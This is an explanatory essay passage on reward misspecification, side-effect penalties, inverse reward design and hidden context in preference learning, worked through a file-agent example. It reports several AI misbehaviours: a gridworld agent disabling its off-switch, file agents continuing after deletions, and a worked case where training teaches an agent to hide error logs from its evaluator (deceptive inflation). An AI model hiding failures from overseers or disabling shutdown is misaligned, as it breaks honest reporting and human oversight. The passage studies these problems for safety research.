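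The full method achieved the best possible outcome in all five gridworlds, compared with three for the original form of relative reachability and two for an ordinary learning agent. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five if it adopted their baseline and their use of absolute change. The full method planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model. A version without a model passed four of the tests but disabled its off-switch in the fifth, because its one-step comparison missed most of the delayed effect. As few as five random auxiliary rewards were enough to prevent a side effect.

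Reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent can earn nothing under any auxiliary reward. The penalty for finishing therefore equals the scale, and the net reward for a goal worth 1 is 1 − *λ*, where *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. With the default *λ* of 0.67 this is 0.33, but when *λ* is above 1 the agent never finishes the task.

### When the task is itself a large change

Suppose a user's files are in a folder and a backup, and the agent can delete either copy or recreate it from the other. The four possible states are both copies, only the folder, only the backup, and neither. With *γ*ᵣ = 1, the agent can reach all four from any state that has at least one copy. Once both copies are gone, it can reach only that state. The relative reachability penalty is therefore 0 for deleting the folder when a backup exists and 3/4 for deleting the last copy. The penalty distinguishes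 the two cases even if the reward has no term for backups, but the agent's model of the environment must still represent them.

The penalty even helps with the court order, because the company will overwrite the backup. If that happens in 30 days and the forecast uses *γ* = 0.99 per day, deleting the folder has a deviation of 0.99³⁰ × 3/4, or about 0.55.

But the deviation is the same for a folder of old drafts that the user wants permanently deleted. If a requested deletion earns +1, the agent deletes both folders when *λ* is below about 1.8 and neither when it is above. No value of *λ* makes the agent delete one folder and keep the other, because the penalty measures how much the agent can no longer undo and does not depend on who objects. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps using human feedback, but somebody would then have to know which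 states those are.

Later work found these penalties hard to apply outside small gridworlds. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a larger test environment based on Conway's Game of Life and concluded that both penalties needed more research before use in large, changing environments. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) applied attainable utility preservation in SafeLife with a single auxiliary reward, because learning to pursue random auxiliary rewards there would have required far too much experience. A review, *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021), found that the baseline, the measure of deviation and the strength of the penalty were each hard to choose in practice.

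Penalizing harm can also make agents less helpful. In an experiment in *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents could grant each other favours, some of which were traps that harmed an absent team. A penalty for harming that team reduced the rate of harm among trap favours from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent. It also reduced the share of favours granted from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent, and the success rate of the agents who asked for favours fell by the same amount. The penalty targeted a specified harm, which should be easier than penalizing change in general.

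File agents also lack the accurate model of consequences that the gridworld agents had, and an agent cannot calculate a penalty for a deletion it does not recognize. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 207 incidents and exploits involving agents and file systems, 39 per cent of which included deletion. In 68 per cent of the cases where a report recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

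### The written reward as evidence

Alice's training maps contained no lava. A reward that penalized lava would have produced the same behaviour on those maps as the one she wrote, so her choice is not evidence that she is indifferent to lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues base inverse reward design on this point. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a proxy reward if the behaviour it produces in the training environment scores well under the true reward.

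In their model, rewards are weighted sums of features. Let *w* be the true weights and *w*ₚ the weights Alice wrote. Let *φ*ₚ be the feature totals that the robot collects on average in training when it pursues *w*ₚ. The true value of this behaviour is *w*·*φ*ₚ, the sum of each feature total times its true weight. The likelihood of Alice's choice is

P(*w*ₚ | *w*) = exp(*β* *w*·*φ*ₚ) / *Z*(*w*)

The number *β* expresses how good Alice is at writing rewards. If it is 0, she picks one at random. *Z*(*w*) adds up the same exponential over every proxy she could have written, so that the probabilities sum to 1. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

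P(*w* | *w*ₚ) ∝ P(*w*) × exp(*β* *w*·*φ*ₚ) / *Z*(*w*)

Suppose the true weight of grass is 0 or −10, with equal prior probability. On the training map, the robot can cross one grass cell or take a detour that loses 2 points. Alice can write a proxy that penalizes grass, so the robot takes the detour, or one that ignores grass, so it crosses. She writes the one that penalizes grass. With *β* = 1, the probability that she makes this choice is e⁻²/(e⁻² + e⁻¹⁰), or about 0.9997, if the true weight is −10, and e⁻²/(e⁻² + 1), or about 0.12, if it is 0. The posterior probability that the true weight is −10 is therefore about 89 per cent.

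Now suppose the lava weight is also 0 or −10 with equal prior probability. The map has no lava, so the lava total is zero for every proxy and the lava weight does not affect the likelihood. The posterior stays at 50 per cent for each value, however skilled Alice is.

The difficult part to compute is *Z*(*w*), because the program must work out how the robot would behave under every possible proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. The first uses a random sample of proxies. The second treats the proxy's behaviour in training as *β* expert demonstrations and infers a reward from them with inverse reinforcement learning, an existing method for learning rewards from behaviour. The number of demonstrations is larger when Alice is assumed to be more skilled.

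The robot then has to act on its uncertainty. Suppose a path over two lava cells saves four steps worth 1 point each.

| How the robot judges the shortcut | Calculation | Value compared with the longer path |
|---|---|---|
| Literal reward | 4 + 2 × 0 | 4 |
| Expected value | 4 + 2 × (−5) | −6 |
| Worst case | 4 + 2 × (−10) | −16 |

A literal robot takes the shortcut and the other two avoid it. If the probability of −10 were only 10 per cent, the expected value would be +2, and only the robot that plans for the worst case would stay off the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues choose worst-case planning because maximizing the expected value is equivalent to using the average weights, which ignores how uncertain they are.

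Worst-case planning requires a reference point because adding a constant to a feature can change which path has the best worst case, even though it does not change which has the highest expected value. In preliminary tests, the average of the features from training worked best as the reference point. Taking the worst case separately at each step, instead of once for the whole path, also helped, because a sampled set of weights then had to assign low reward to only one kind of terrain at a time.

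### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a gridworld called Lavaland. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps were 5 per cent lava, 66.5 per cent dirt and 28.5 per cent grass. They measured how often the robot entered a lava cell.

In the simplest condition, the robot had a feature for each terrain, including lava, but never encountered lava in training. In another, it had two sensors that agreed during training. On the test maps, the first sensor read lava as grass and the second read it as the target, so a robot that relied on the second sensor would head for the lava. With inverse reward design and worst-case planning, the robot went to the real target, on which both sensors agreed. The method clearly reduced entries into lava in both conditions.

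The more realistic conditions had no feature for lava. The robot observed 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. Alice wanted +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one version, she fitted a linear reward to 1,000 samples of these three terrains. Using the method, the robot avoided lava about as well as it had in the simpler conditions. Many sets of weights fit the familiar terrains equally well but give lava different values, and the worst of them gives it a low value.

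In the other version, a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, and the reward depended on its output. Both the literal robot and the one using inverse reward design did much worse. The classifier was quite likely to mistake at least one lava cell for the target, and inverse reward design had to infer its uncertainty from output that already distorted the original observations.

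These results show that a robot can be cautious about terrain that the designer did not anticipate and the features were not designed to represent. But the maps were small, the designer was simulated, and the robot solved each planning problem explicitly, which would be slow in a complex environment.

### What limits the method

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot which plans for the worst case also avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. If a new terrain is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 per cell, the shortcut over two cells has an expected value of 4 and a worst case of −16, so the robot avoids it and never learns what the terrain is worth. A file agent that refused to touch any unfamiliar folder would be of little use to someone who creates folders every day. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the robot should use its uncertainty to decide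 what to ask the designer.

The result also depends on the prior. In the lava example, the posterior equals the prior, so the robot's caution comes entirely from the assumption that lava might be bad. The robot uses inverse reward design to infer that Alice's reward should not change this assumption.

The robot must also detect that something is new. If a protected folder carries an unfamiliar marker, a file agent can be uncertain about it, just as the robot was about the 50 numbers. But if the court order exists only as a letter in the legal department, the folder looks ordinary and the agent deletes it. Even when the novelty is visible, the set of possible rewards must include one close to the right one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the robot saw terrain types as colour values, a linear reward probably could not represent what Alice wants.

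Krakovna and colleagues object that inverse reward design assumes the written reward is right for the training environment. Suppose the designer forgot that the training machine had shared folders, and her reward led the agent to delete them. Under inverse reward design, the agent would take this as evidence that she does not mind, which would reinforce her mistake. A penalty on irreversible change would still discourage the deletion.

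### When the designer misjudges the agent

A designer who knows what she wants can still write the wrong reward if she is mistaken about what the agent's actions do. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) describes an agent that can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, and the designer has confused them. Similarly, the designer of an agent that manages files might believe that the "archive" command keeps a copy and "purge" does not, when the reverse is true.

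Mechergui and Sreedharan use the switches to prove that there may be no reward that the designer would accept as correct and that also leads the real agent to the safe state. They conclude that methods that look for a single true reward, such as inverse reward design, cannot work in such cases, and that the agent should instead infer which states the designer expects it to reach or avoid.

The proof depends on the form of the reward. The agent cannot act in an end state, so *R*(*s*, *a*) can only score pressing a switch. With *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*), the designer could give +1 for arriving in the safe state, and an agent that knew what each switch did would press the right one. The broader concern remains, however, because designers may leave out states they wrongly think the agent cannot reach, such as the top of a table it can jump onto.

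Mechergui and Sreedharan's algorithm takes the designer's beliefs about the environment as given. The designer cannot object to a state that an optimal policy would visit in the environment she imagines, because otherwise she would have written a different reward. States that no optimal policy visits there may be forbidden, and states that every optimal policy visits may be goals. The algorithm looks for a policy in the real environment that avoids all the possibly forbidden states and visits all the possible goals. If there is none, it asks the designer about the states that prevent one.

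The new algorithm was tested on five kinds of gridworld in several sizes. The average number of questions it asked ranged from 1.4 to about 14, with the highest average on a grid of 121 cells. A simplified version of inverse reward design violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average, while the new algorithm is guaranteed to violate none. The comparison is weak because the simplified version did not calculate a posterior and could not ask questions.

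### How much a fixed reward would have to contain

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a designer would have to communicate in advance for a very capable agent to be safe. In their model, the agent knows its environment and chooses the best policy under a proxy reward that depends only on outcomes. They measure the information the proxy contains about the true reward in bits, and prove that it must be at least

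(1/*p*) × *D*(*v*, *ε*), where *D*(*v*, *ε*) = *v* log₂(*v*/*ε*) + (1 − *v*) log₂((1 − *v*)/(1 − *ε*))

Here *v* is the average true reward below which the result counts as catastrophic, and *ε* is the average true reward from pursuing an unrelated goal, plus half its standard deviation. Each outcome has a probability that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over environments, and *p* is the highest of these averages. If *p* is small, the proxy has to identify many good outcomes so that at least one is attainable.

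With *v* = 0.5 and *ε* = 0.01, *D* is about 2.3 bits. If *p* is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, which is less than 300 kilobytes. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive amount for a coding agent because they suppose that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that the proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But *D*, the first factor in their formula, depends on how rare good outcomes are, not on how long one takes to describe. *D* would reach terabytes only if good outcomes were almost unimaginably rare.

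The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other, but features are meant to provide that information. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes with the same value. They argue that grouping does not help much if each outcome in a group is as attainable as the whole group. That condition seems wrong for a file agent, which can nearly always bring about some outcome where the files are unchanged but cannot choose everything else that happens. If such outcomes formed a group with one value, *p* would be close to 1 and the bound would fall to a few bits.

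The result is therefore better evidence about agents that have no reliable safe option than about the file agent. Marklund and colleagues also prove that, under a mild condition, even a proxy with very little information can improve on the starting point if a constraint keeps the agent close enough to its initial behaviour. The constraint also limits how much good the agent can do. They also propose continuing to update the reward, partly by letting the agent ask the designer about outcomes it is unsure of.

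### Asking the designer

Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, choose such questions systematically. In their example, Alice wants an assistant to buy cheap flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. In training, the assistant picks the best option, a $7 nonstop flight, once she has penalized price and layovers. She never notices that overnight flights have no penalty, and the assistant later buys one.

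Inverse reward design would leave the assistant unsure about overnight flights, because Alice's reward shows only that the $7 flight was the best. Mindermann and colleagues therefore ask her to compare inferior options by choosing between two reward functions, one that would lead to a $6 overnight flight and one that would lead to an $8 daytime flight. She picks the second, which shows that she would rather pay $2 more than fly overnight.

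The program selects the question with the highest expected information gain:

*H*(answer) − the average of *H*(answer | true reward)

*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term favours questions whose answers are hard to predict, and the second removes uncertainty that comes only from Alice's mistakes. In the earlier example, if she answers without error, a question that settles the weight of grass gives about 0.49 bits of information, since the robot is already 89 per cent sure, while one that settles the weight of lava gives a full bit.

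However, the lava question has to use a map with lava on it. Mindermann and colleagues infer the true reward from the behaviour that each candidate reward would produce in the training environment. If that environment contains no lava, candidates that differ only in their lava weight produce the same behaviour, and her answer can't distinguish between them. The flight example works because the training set included overnight flights, although none was the best choice. The method therefore helps with facts that were present in training but made no difference to the best behaviour, but not with facts that were absent from training.

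Mindermann and colleagues ran their tests with simulated designers, on a task with 100 flights and on a 10-by-10 gridworld. After as few as five small, random questions, behaviour in new environments was better than with full inverse reward design, and choosing the questions by information gain improved it further. The program could also use questions about simple linear rewards to infer a true reward with hundreds of interactions between features. People might answer less reliably than the simulated designers, especially when two candidate rewards differ in many ways at once, so they also designed questions in which Alice sets only a few weights.

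Language-model agents do not necessarily learn to ask for clarification. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that in new tasks with an ambiguous contact, none of the trained agents asked which person the user meant. The paper concludes that agents need positive examples of asking.

A designer can instead use software outside the agent to require a check before it acts. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), users falsely accused agents of making mistakes, and the agents often damaged correct work in response. One safeguard blocked destructive commands until the agent cited evidence from the workspace or the user confirmed a second time. It reduced this over-correction by about 72 per cent across two models. The safeguard needs a rule for recognizing destructive commands, but the designer does not have to list the situations in which running them would be wrong.

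Asking for confirmation helps only if the person asked knows the relevant facts. The user who has not heard of the court order would confirm the deletion even if asked twice. To protect that folder, the safeguard would have to ask the legal department or check a register of court orders before allowing the command.

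## How preference data hide the context of a judgment

The rewards discussed so far all started with something a designer wrote, but developers of language models more often learn the reward from people. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one, and the developer trains a reward model to predict such choices. Nobody has to list the states, because the model generalizes from examples. However, the model's score can depend only on the prompt and the response, while an annotator's choice often depends on facts in neither.

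### Fitting scores to choices

Let *x* be the prompt, including any earlier conversation, and let *y* be a response. The reward model gives the response a score *r*(*x*, *y*). Developers usually connect scores to choices with a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(*y*₁ beats *y*₂ | *x*) = *σ*(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)), where *σ*(*t*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

If two responses have the same score, each wins half the time. A response that scores 1 point higher wins about 73 per cent of the time, and one that scores 5 points higher wins 99.3 per cent. Training adjusts the model's parameters to minimize the sum, over all comparisons, of

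−log *σ*(*r*(*x*, chosen response) − *r*(*x*, rejected response))

A comparison adds 0.31 to this sum if the model gave the chosen response a 73 per cent chance of winning, and 1.31 if it gave it 27 per cent. The sum depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same number to every score for a prompt doesn't change it.

A neural network trained this way also scores prompts that no annotator has seen. After training on many comparisons about photo folders, for example, it may give sensible scores to deletions of music folders, which a table of rewards could not do. But, like a reward computed from screenshots, it gives the same score to different situations that produce the same prompt and response.

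### What the annotator knows or assumes

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as any information that affects people's judgments but is not an input to the reward model.

The hidden context is often an assumption about the user. If the prompt is "clear out the old project folder", one annotator may assume that a backup exists and another that it does not. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, note that the best answer to a medical question may depend on whether the user is a doctor, and the best answer to an etiquette question may depend on where the user lives. They cite studies in which annotators agreed on only about 65 per cent of comparisons.

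Differences between annotators are also hidden context, because developers usually pool the data without recording who made each choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college and learns from their feedback. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training therefore teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less often, which is slightly better for most users and much worse for those who need the money.

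Even one annotator may apply different criteria at different times. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, note that a single choice combines judgments about helpfulness, correctness, safety, politeness and clarity, and the model's training data record only which response won.

In other cases the annotator could not see a relevant fact, such as whether the backup works. Her choice then depends on both what she believes about that fact and what she values, like the choice of the administrator who could not see the backups.

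### A majority with little at stake

Suppose a user asks the file agent to clear a folder. In response 1, the agent deletes the folder at once, and in response 2, it asks for confirmation first. In 80 per cent of cases a backup exists, and response 1 is better by 1 unit because it saves the user a step. In the other 20 per cent there is no backup, and response 2 is better by 5 units. Each annotator knows which case she is judging, but the prompt contains no information about backups.

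On average, response 1 is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2 compared with response 2, so expected utility favours asking first. To find out what the reward model learns, we need the share of comparisons that response 1 wins. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) calculates this share by averaging the annotators' Bradley–Terry probabilities. Here it is

0.8 × *σ*(1) + 0.2 × *σ*(−5) ≈ 0.585 + 0.001 = 0.586

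Response 1 wins about 59 per cent of comparisons, so the reward model scores it log(0.586/0.414), or about 0.35, higher than response 2. An agent trained to maximize the score deletes the folder without asking.

The strong preference has so little influence because a comparison records which response won but not by how much. A response that is better by 5 units already wins almost every time, so a larger advantage hardly changes the data. If asking first were better by 500 units when there is no backup, its expected utility would be 99.2 units higher than that of response 1, but response 1 would still win 58 per cent of comparisons.

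### The Borda rule

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard training combines hidden contexts by a voting rule called the Borda count, so the fitted scores rank responses in the same order as their Borda counts. A response's Borda count is the probability that it beats another response, averaged over the other responses and the hidden contexts.

This follows from the training loss. When the loss is minimised without the small penalty on large scores that is sometimes added, the reward model's predicted wins for each response add up to that response's wins in the data. A response with more wins therefore needs a higher score. In their model, annotators make no errors once the context is fixed, so response 1 would win 80 per cent of comparisons in the example above instead of 59, but the reward model would favour it either way.

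The rule has some less obvious effects when there are three responses. Suppose the agent can archive the folder, ask first or delete it. Sixty per cent of annotators rank these "archive, ask, delete". The other 40 per cent assume that the disk is nearly full, which would make archiving useless, and rank them "ask, delete, archive". If all the annotators choose without error, the results are as follows.

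| Response | Wins against archive | Wins against ask | Wins against delete | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Ask | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Delete | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Archiving beats each alternative in a direct comparison, but asking gets the highest score because it always beats deletion. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of the Borda rule. The result also depends on which responses the developer includes. If the developer left out deletion, archiving would win 60 per cent of the remaining comparisons and get the higher score.

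Annotators can exploit this by misreporting their preferences. If the 60 per cent who prefer archiving claim that asking is the worst option, the averages become 60 per cent for archiving, 50 for deletion and 40 for asking, so their favourite wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that people who want to influence a model have a reason to misreport this way.

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly drawn pairs and a model that can assign any score to any response. Neither assumption holds exactly in practice, so the theorem describes a tendency more than it gives a precise prediction. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) also points out that how much training raises the probability of a response depends on the model's behaviour before training as well as on the score.

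### When the Borda rule and expected utility agree

Hidden context does not distort the ranking of two responses if one is better than the other in every context. The better response has the higher Borda count because it also does better than the other against any third response. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) uses a result of this kind to argue that pooling a crowd's preferences can preserve the safety preferences its members share.

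Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the two rules agree when hidden context acts like ordinary noise, which roughly means that it shifts the utility of each response by an independent random amount, drawn from the same distribution for every response. The missing backup violates this condition because it makes deletion much worse and leaves the value of asking nearly unchanged.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no training method can, in general, recover expected utility from the same comparisons. Suppose again that annotators choose without error, but that the advantage of asking first is 3 units instead of 5. Expected utility now favours deleting at once, by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2. But response 1 still wins exactly 80 per cent of comparisons, so no method can distinguish the two cases.

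But expected utility is not obviously the right target when the contexts are different people. It requires a common scale for how much each person cares, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. This objection is weaker in the case of the missing backup, where the same user could be in either situation and would want the agent to weigh the possible loss.

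### Learning a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the reward model should output a distribution of scores for each response, which they call distributional preference learning. In one version, the model gives a mean *μ* and a standard deviation *s* for each response, and the probability that response *a* beats response *b* is

Φ((*μ*ₐ − *μ*ᵦ)/√(*s*ₐ² + *s*ᵦ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version spreads probability over a fixed set of possible scores. A wide distribution suggests that people judged the response by different standards or in different circumstances. Unlike uncertainty from a small sample, this spread does not vanish with more data.

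They tested the method on an Anthropic dataset in which annotators judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. When a developer pools the halves, the criterion becomes hidden context. The test used "jailbreak" prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The jailbreak rate below is the share of these prompts for which the reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. Helpfulness accuracy is how often its ranking matched the annotators' on ordinary prompts.

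| Reward model | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution over fixed scores, judged by the mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same model, judged by its 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distribution alone did not help, since ranking responses by its mean put harmful answers first more often than the standard model did. The improvement came from judging each response by the low end of its range, which penalizes responses that do well by one criterion and badly by the other.

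The method can also detect hidden context even when nobody knows what that context is. To do this, Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate the share of the variation in scores that the visible text accounts for. With the mean-and-deviation version, that share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two together.

A developer who finds a wide range of scores for deletions can tell that the prompt lacks some information, but not that the missing information is about the backup. If the agent then judges such deletions by the low end of that range, it becomes cautious about all of them, as the agent in Lavaland did under worst-case planning. Pitis and colleagues object that a distribution of scores leaves the context implicit, and propose stating it.

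### Error in the context and error given the context

Stating the context can work better than any fixed compromise. In the example with the missing backup, always asking first beats always deleting by 0.2 units on average. An agent that knew whether a backup existed could delete when there was one and ask otherwise, which is 0.8 units better than always asking.

Pitis and colleagues analyse this by splitting the reward model's task into working out the context and judging the responses in that context. Suppose the possible contexts are numbered, and for context *i* let

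- *p*ᵢ be its true probability, given the prompt
- *q*ᵢ be the probability that the model assigns to it
- *d*ᵢ be the true difference in utility between the two responses
- *e*ᵢ be the model's estimate of that difference

The true difference for the prompt as a whole is *d* = Σ *p*ᵢ*d*ᵢ, where Σ means the sum over all contexts, and the model's estimate is *e* = Σ *q*ᵢ*e*ᵢ. Adding and subtracting Σ *p*ᵢ*e*ᵢ gives

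*d* − *e* = Σ *p*ᵢ(*d*ᵢ − *e*ᵢ) + Σ *e*ᵢ(*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ)

Since the size of a sum is never more than the sum of the sizes,

|*d* − *e*| ≤ Σ *p*ᵢ|*d*ᵢ − *e*ᵢ| + Σ |*e*ᵢ||*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ|

The first sum is the error in judging responses when the context is known, and the second is the error in inferring the context. An error about the context has a larger effect when the model predicts that the choice of response matters a lot in that context.

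In the backup example, the true probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, and the true differences are +1 and −5. Suppose the model estimates the probabilities as 0.9 and 0.1 and the differences as +1 and −4. It calculates 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5, but the true answer is −0.2, so its error is 0.7. The first sum is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 and the second is 1 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.1 = 0.5, which also add up to 0.7. Most of the 0.7 comes from overestimating how often a backup exists.

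The trade-off between the two errors depends on how detailed the context is. With no added context, which is how developers normally train reward models, there is nothing to infer, and all the error comes from predicting a preference from the prompt alone. At the other extreme, a context such as "the preferred response is the one that asks first" makes judging the responses trivial, but finding the right context is as hard as writing the right answer. Pitis and colleagues conjecture that the trade-off between these extremes is smooth. A useful context, such as "the user has no backup", would settle many comparisons without naming the answer to any of them.

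If a model judges well once it knows the context, a developer might gain more by paying annotators to write down the context than by paying them to make more choices. Pitis and colleagues study whether models judge well when given the context, using pairs of contexts that reverse a preference.

The bound treats expected utility as the correct answer and assumes that the model's scores can be written as an average over contexts, although the model never learns the probabilities *q*ᵢ in standard training. The bound also depends on the contexts the developer chose, which may omit a fact such as the court order.

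### Evaluators who see only part of the situation

When an evaluator lacks a relevant fact, training can reward an agent for changing what she sees. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies an agent that knows the full state and an evaluator who sees only observations of it, such as a log. The evaluator uses these observations to form a belief about what happened, then compares two runs by the value she expects each to have, following the Bradley–Terry formula.

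If the developer ignores this and trains in the standard way, the agent learns to maximize how good its runs look to her. Lang and colleagues call the average value of a policy as the evaluator perceives it *J*ₒᵦₛ, and its true average value *J*. They also separate her mistakes by direction. *E*⁺ is the average amount by which she overestimates a run, counting zero when she does not, and *E*⁻ is the average amount by which she underestimates one. It follows that

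*J*ₒᵦₛ = *J* + *E*⁺ − *E*⁻

A policy shows deceptive inflation if its *E*⁺ and *J*ₒᵦₛ are both higher than those of the best policy. It shows overjustification if its *E*⁻ and *J* are both lower than those of the best policy.

Lang and colleagues illustrate deceptive inflation with an agent that installs graphics software and can keep error messages out of the log. An agent that makes backups could do the same. Suppose a backup attempt succeeds half the time and a success is worth 6. A failure is worth −5 if the log shows the error and −6 if the agent hides it, because the user then does not know to try again. Not trying is worth 0. When the log is empty, the evaluator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the agent hid a failure and a 90 per cent chance that it never tried, so she values an empty log at −0.6.

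| Policy | True value | Value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Try, and show any error | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Try, and hide any error | 0 | 2.7 |
| Do not try | 0 | −0.6 |

Training selects the policy that hides errors. To prevent this, the evaluator would have to put the chance of a hidden failure above 5/6.

Too much suspicion leads to overjustification. Suppose the backup always succeeds, and the log normally records only errors. A success is still worth 6, but having to scroll through a long report of every copied file lowers the value to the user to 5. If the evaluator thinks a silent log is equally likely to mean success or no attempt, she values it at 3. The agent therefore learns to print the report, which removes her doubt but leaves the user worse off. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting with an adviser on last week's work and leaves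 no time to plan the next steps.

Their main theorem covers cases where each state always produces the same observation. Suppose one policy is optimal according to the evaluator's feedback but not in truth, and another is optimal in truth but not according to the feedback. Then the first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This follows from the equation above, because the first policy has a higher *J*ₒᵦₛ and a lower *J* than the second. Its *E*⁺ − *E*⁻ must therefore be higher, so its *E*⁺ is higher or its *E*⁻ is lower.

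"Deceptive" here describes the effect on the evaluator, whether or not the agent intends it. The theorem concerns optimal policies, which training may not find. Lang and colleagues cite two studies published later in 2024, by Denison and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues, as detailed evidence that language models develop such behaviour when evaluators have limited time or see only part of the situation. They also cite OpenAI's report that its o1 model sometimes knowingly gave incorrect information or left out something important.

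A developer who knows what the evaluator believes after each observation can correct for some of this, but can't always separate the values of two outcomes that look identical to the evaluator. In the software example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was ready to suppress errors, so the evaluator's choices determine only an average value for the two cases. Lang and colleagues call what remains undetermined the "ambiguity". In the example with the long report, the ambiguity is zero, and the evaluator's choices determine the value of every run up to a constant.

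Lang and colleagues tested the correction in four small simulated cases where standard training failed. It found the best policy in three, although they attributed one success to luck because some ambiguity remained. The correction also requires the developer to know the evaluator's beliefs. When there is no ambiguity, small errors about those beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values, but people do not form beliefs about every detail of a complex system. Lang and colleagues therefore suggest modelling only what the evaluator expects about the features that affect the reward. The evaluator could also ask the agent what happened, if the developer can get truthful answers.

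### Learning a new person's preferences from a few choices

If the hidden context is who is judging, a developer could give the reward model some of that person's earlier choices. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) study a model that uses one person's comparisons to predict the next one without retraining, in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*. They conclude that such adaptation to unfamiliar preferences is "fundamentally impossible" when the comparisons record only which response won, even with unlimited data.

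Their theorem covers a narrower case, in which people choose by the Bradley–Terry formula and each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, with weights *θ* that vary from person to person. The model is a simplified transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) with a single layer. It averages a person's choices and applies one fixed linear rule to estimate that person's weights. The theorem shows that for some populations this model predicts some people's choices wrongly, however many examples it is given.

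Suppose, for example, that the two responses in each pair always differ by one unit of a single feature, to which a person gives weight *θ*. A choice counts as +1 if the person picks the response with more of the feature and −1 otherwise. The average choice is then tanh(*θ*/2), which flattens as *θ* grows. It is 0.46 for a person with *θ* = 1 and 0.96 for a person with *θ* = 4. A linear rule that is right for the first person multiplies the average choice by 2.16, so it estimates the second person's weight as 2.1. With that weight, the predicted probability that the second person picks the response with more of the feature is 89 per cent, but the true figure is 98 per cent.

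The choices contain the information, since a different rule could invert the curve. Lang and colleagues cite an earlier proof that if one fully informed person follows the Bradley–Terry formula, their choice probabilities determine the value of each run up to a constant. Methods that adjust some parameters for each person avoid the fixed rule. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes reward models that learn a few shared scoring functions and then fit only a short list of weights to a new annotator, which takes very few comparisons.

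Sun and colleagues' own remedy is to record how long each choice takes. They use the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which evidence for one response or the other builds up with random noise until it reaches a threshold. The average speed and direction of the build-up, called the drift, equal the difference in reward *d*, so people decide faster when they care more. With thresholds at +1/2 and −1/2, the average choice is tanh(*d*/2) and the average time is tanh(*d*/2)/(2*d*). Therefore

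*d* = (average choice)/(2 × average time)

The curve cancels, and a linear rule is enough. Sun and colleagues prove that the prediction error then tends to zero for any new weights, as long as the model is given many comparisons and can average over many annotators who share the same weights.

In simulations with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, using response times raised accuracy on unfamiliar preferences from 69 to 88 per cent but lowered it slightly on familiar ones, from 93 to 91 per cent. With real food choices by 42 people, it raised accuracy for new groups from 63 to 71 per cent after 16 examples, but only from 58 to 61 per cent after four.

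### Response times from people who disagree

Requiring annotators to have the same weights is a serious restriction, because developers often do not know which annotators share preferences. In the backup example, pooling all the annotators despite their different weights gives an average choice of about 0.17 and an average time of about 0.20, so the formula yields *d* ≈ 0.42. This result favours deleting at once, although the true average is −0.2.

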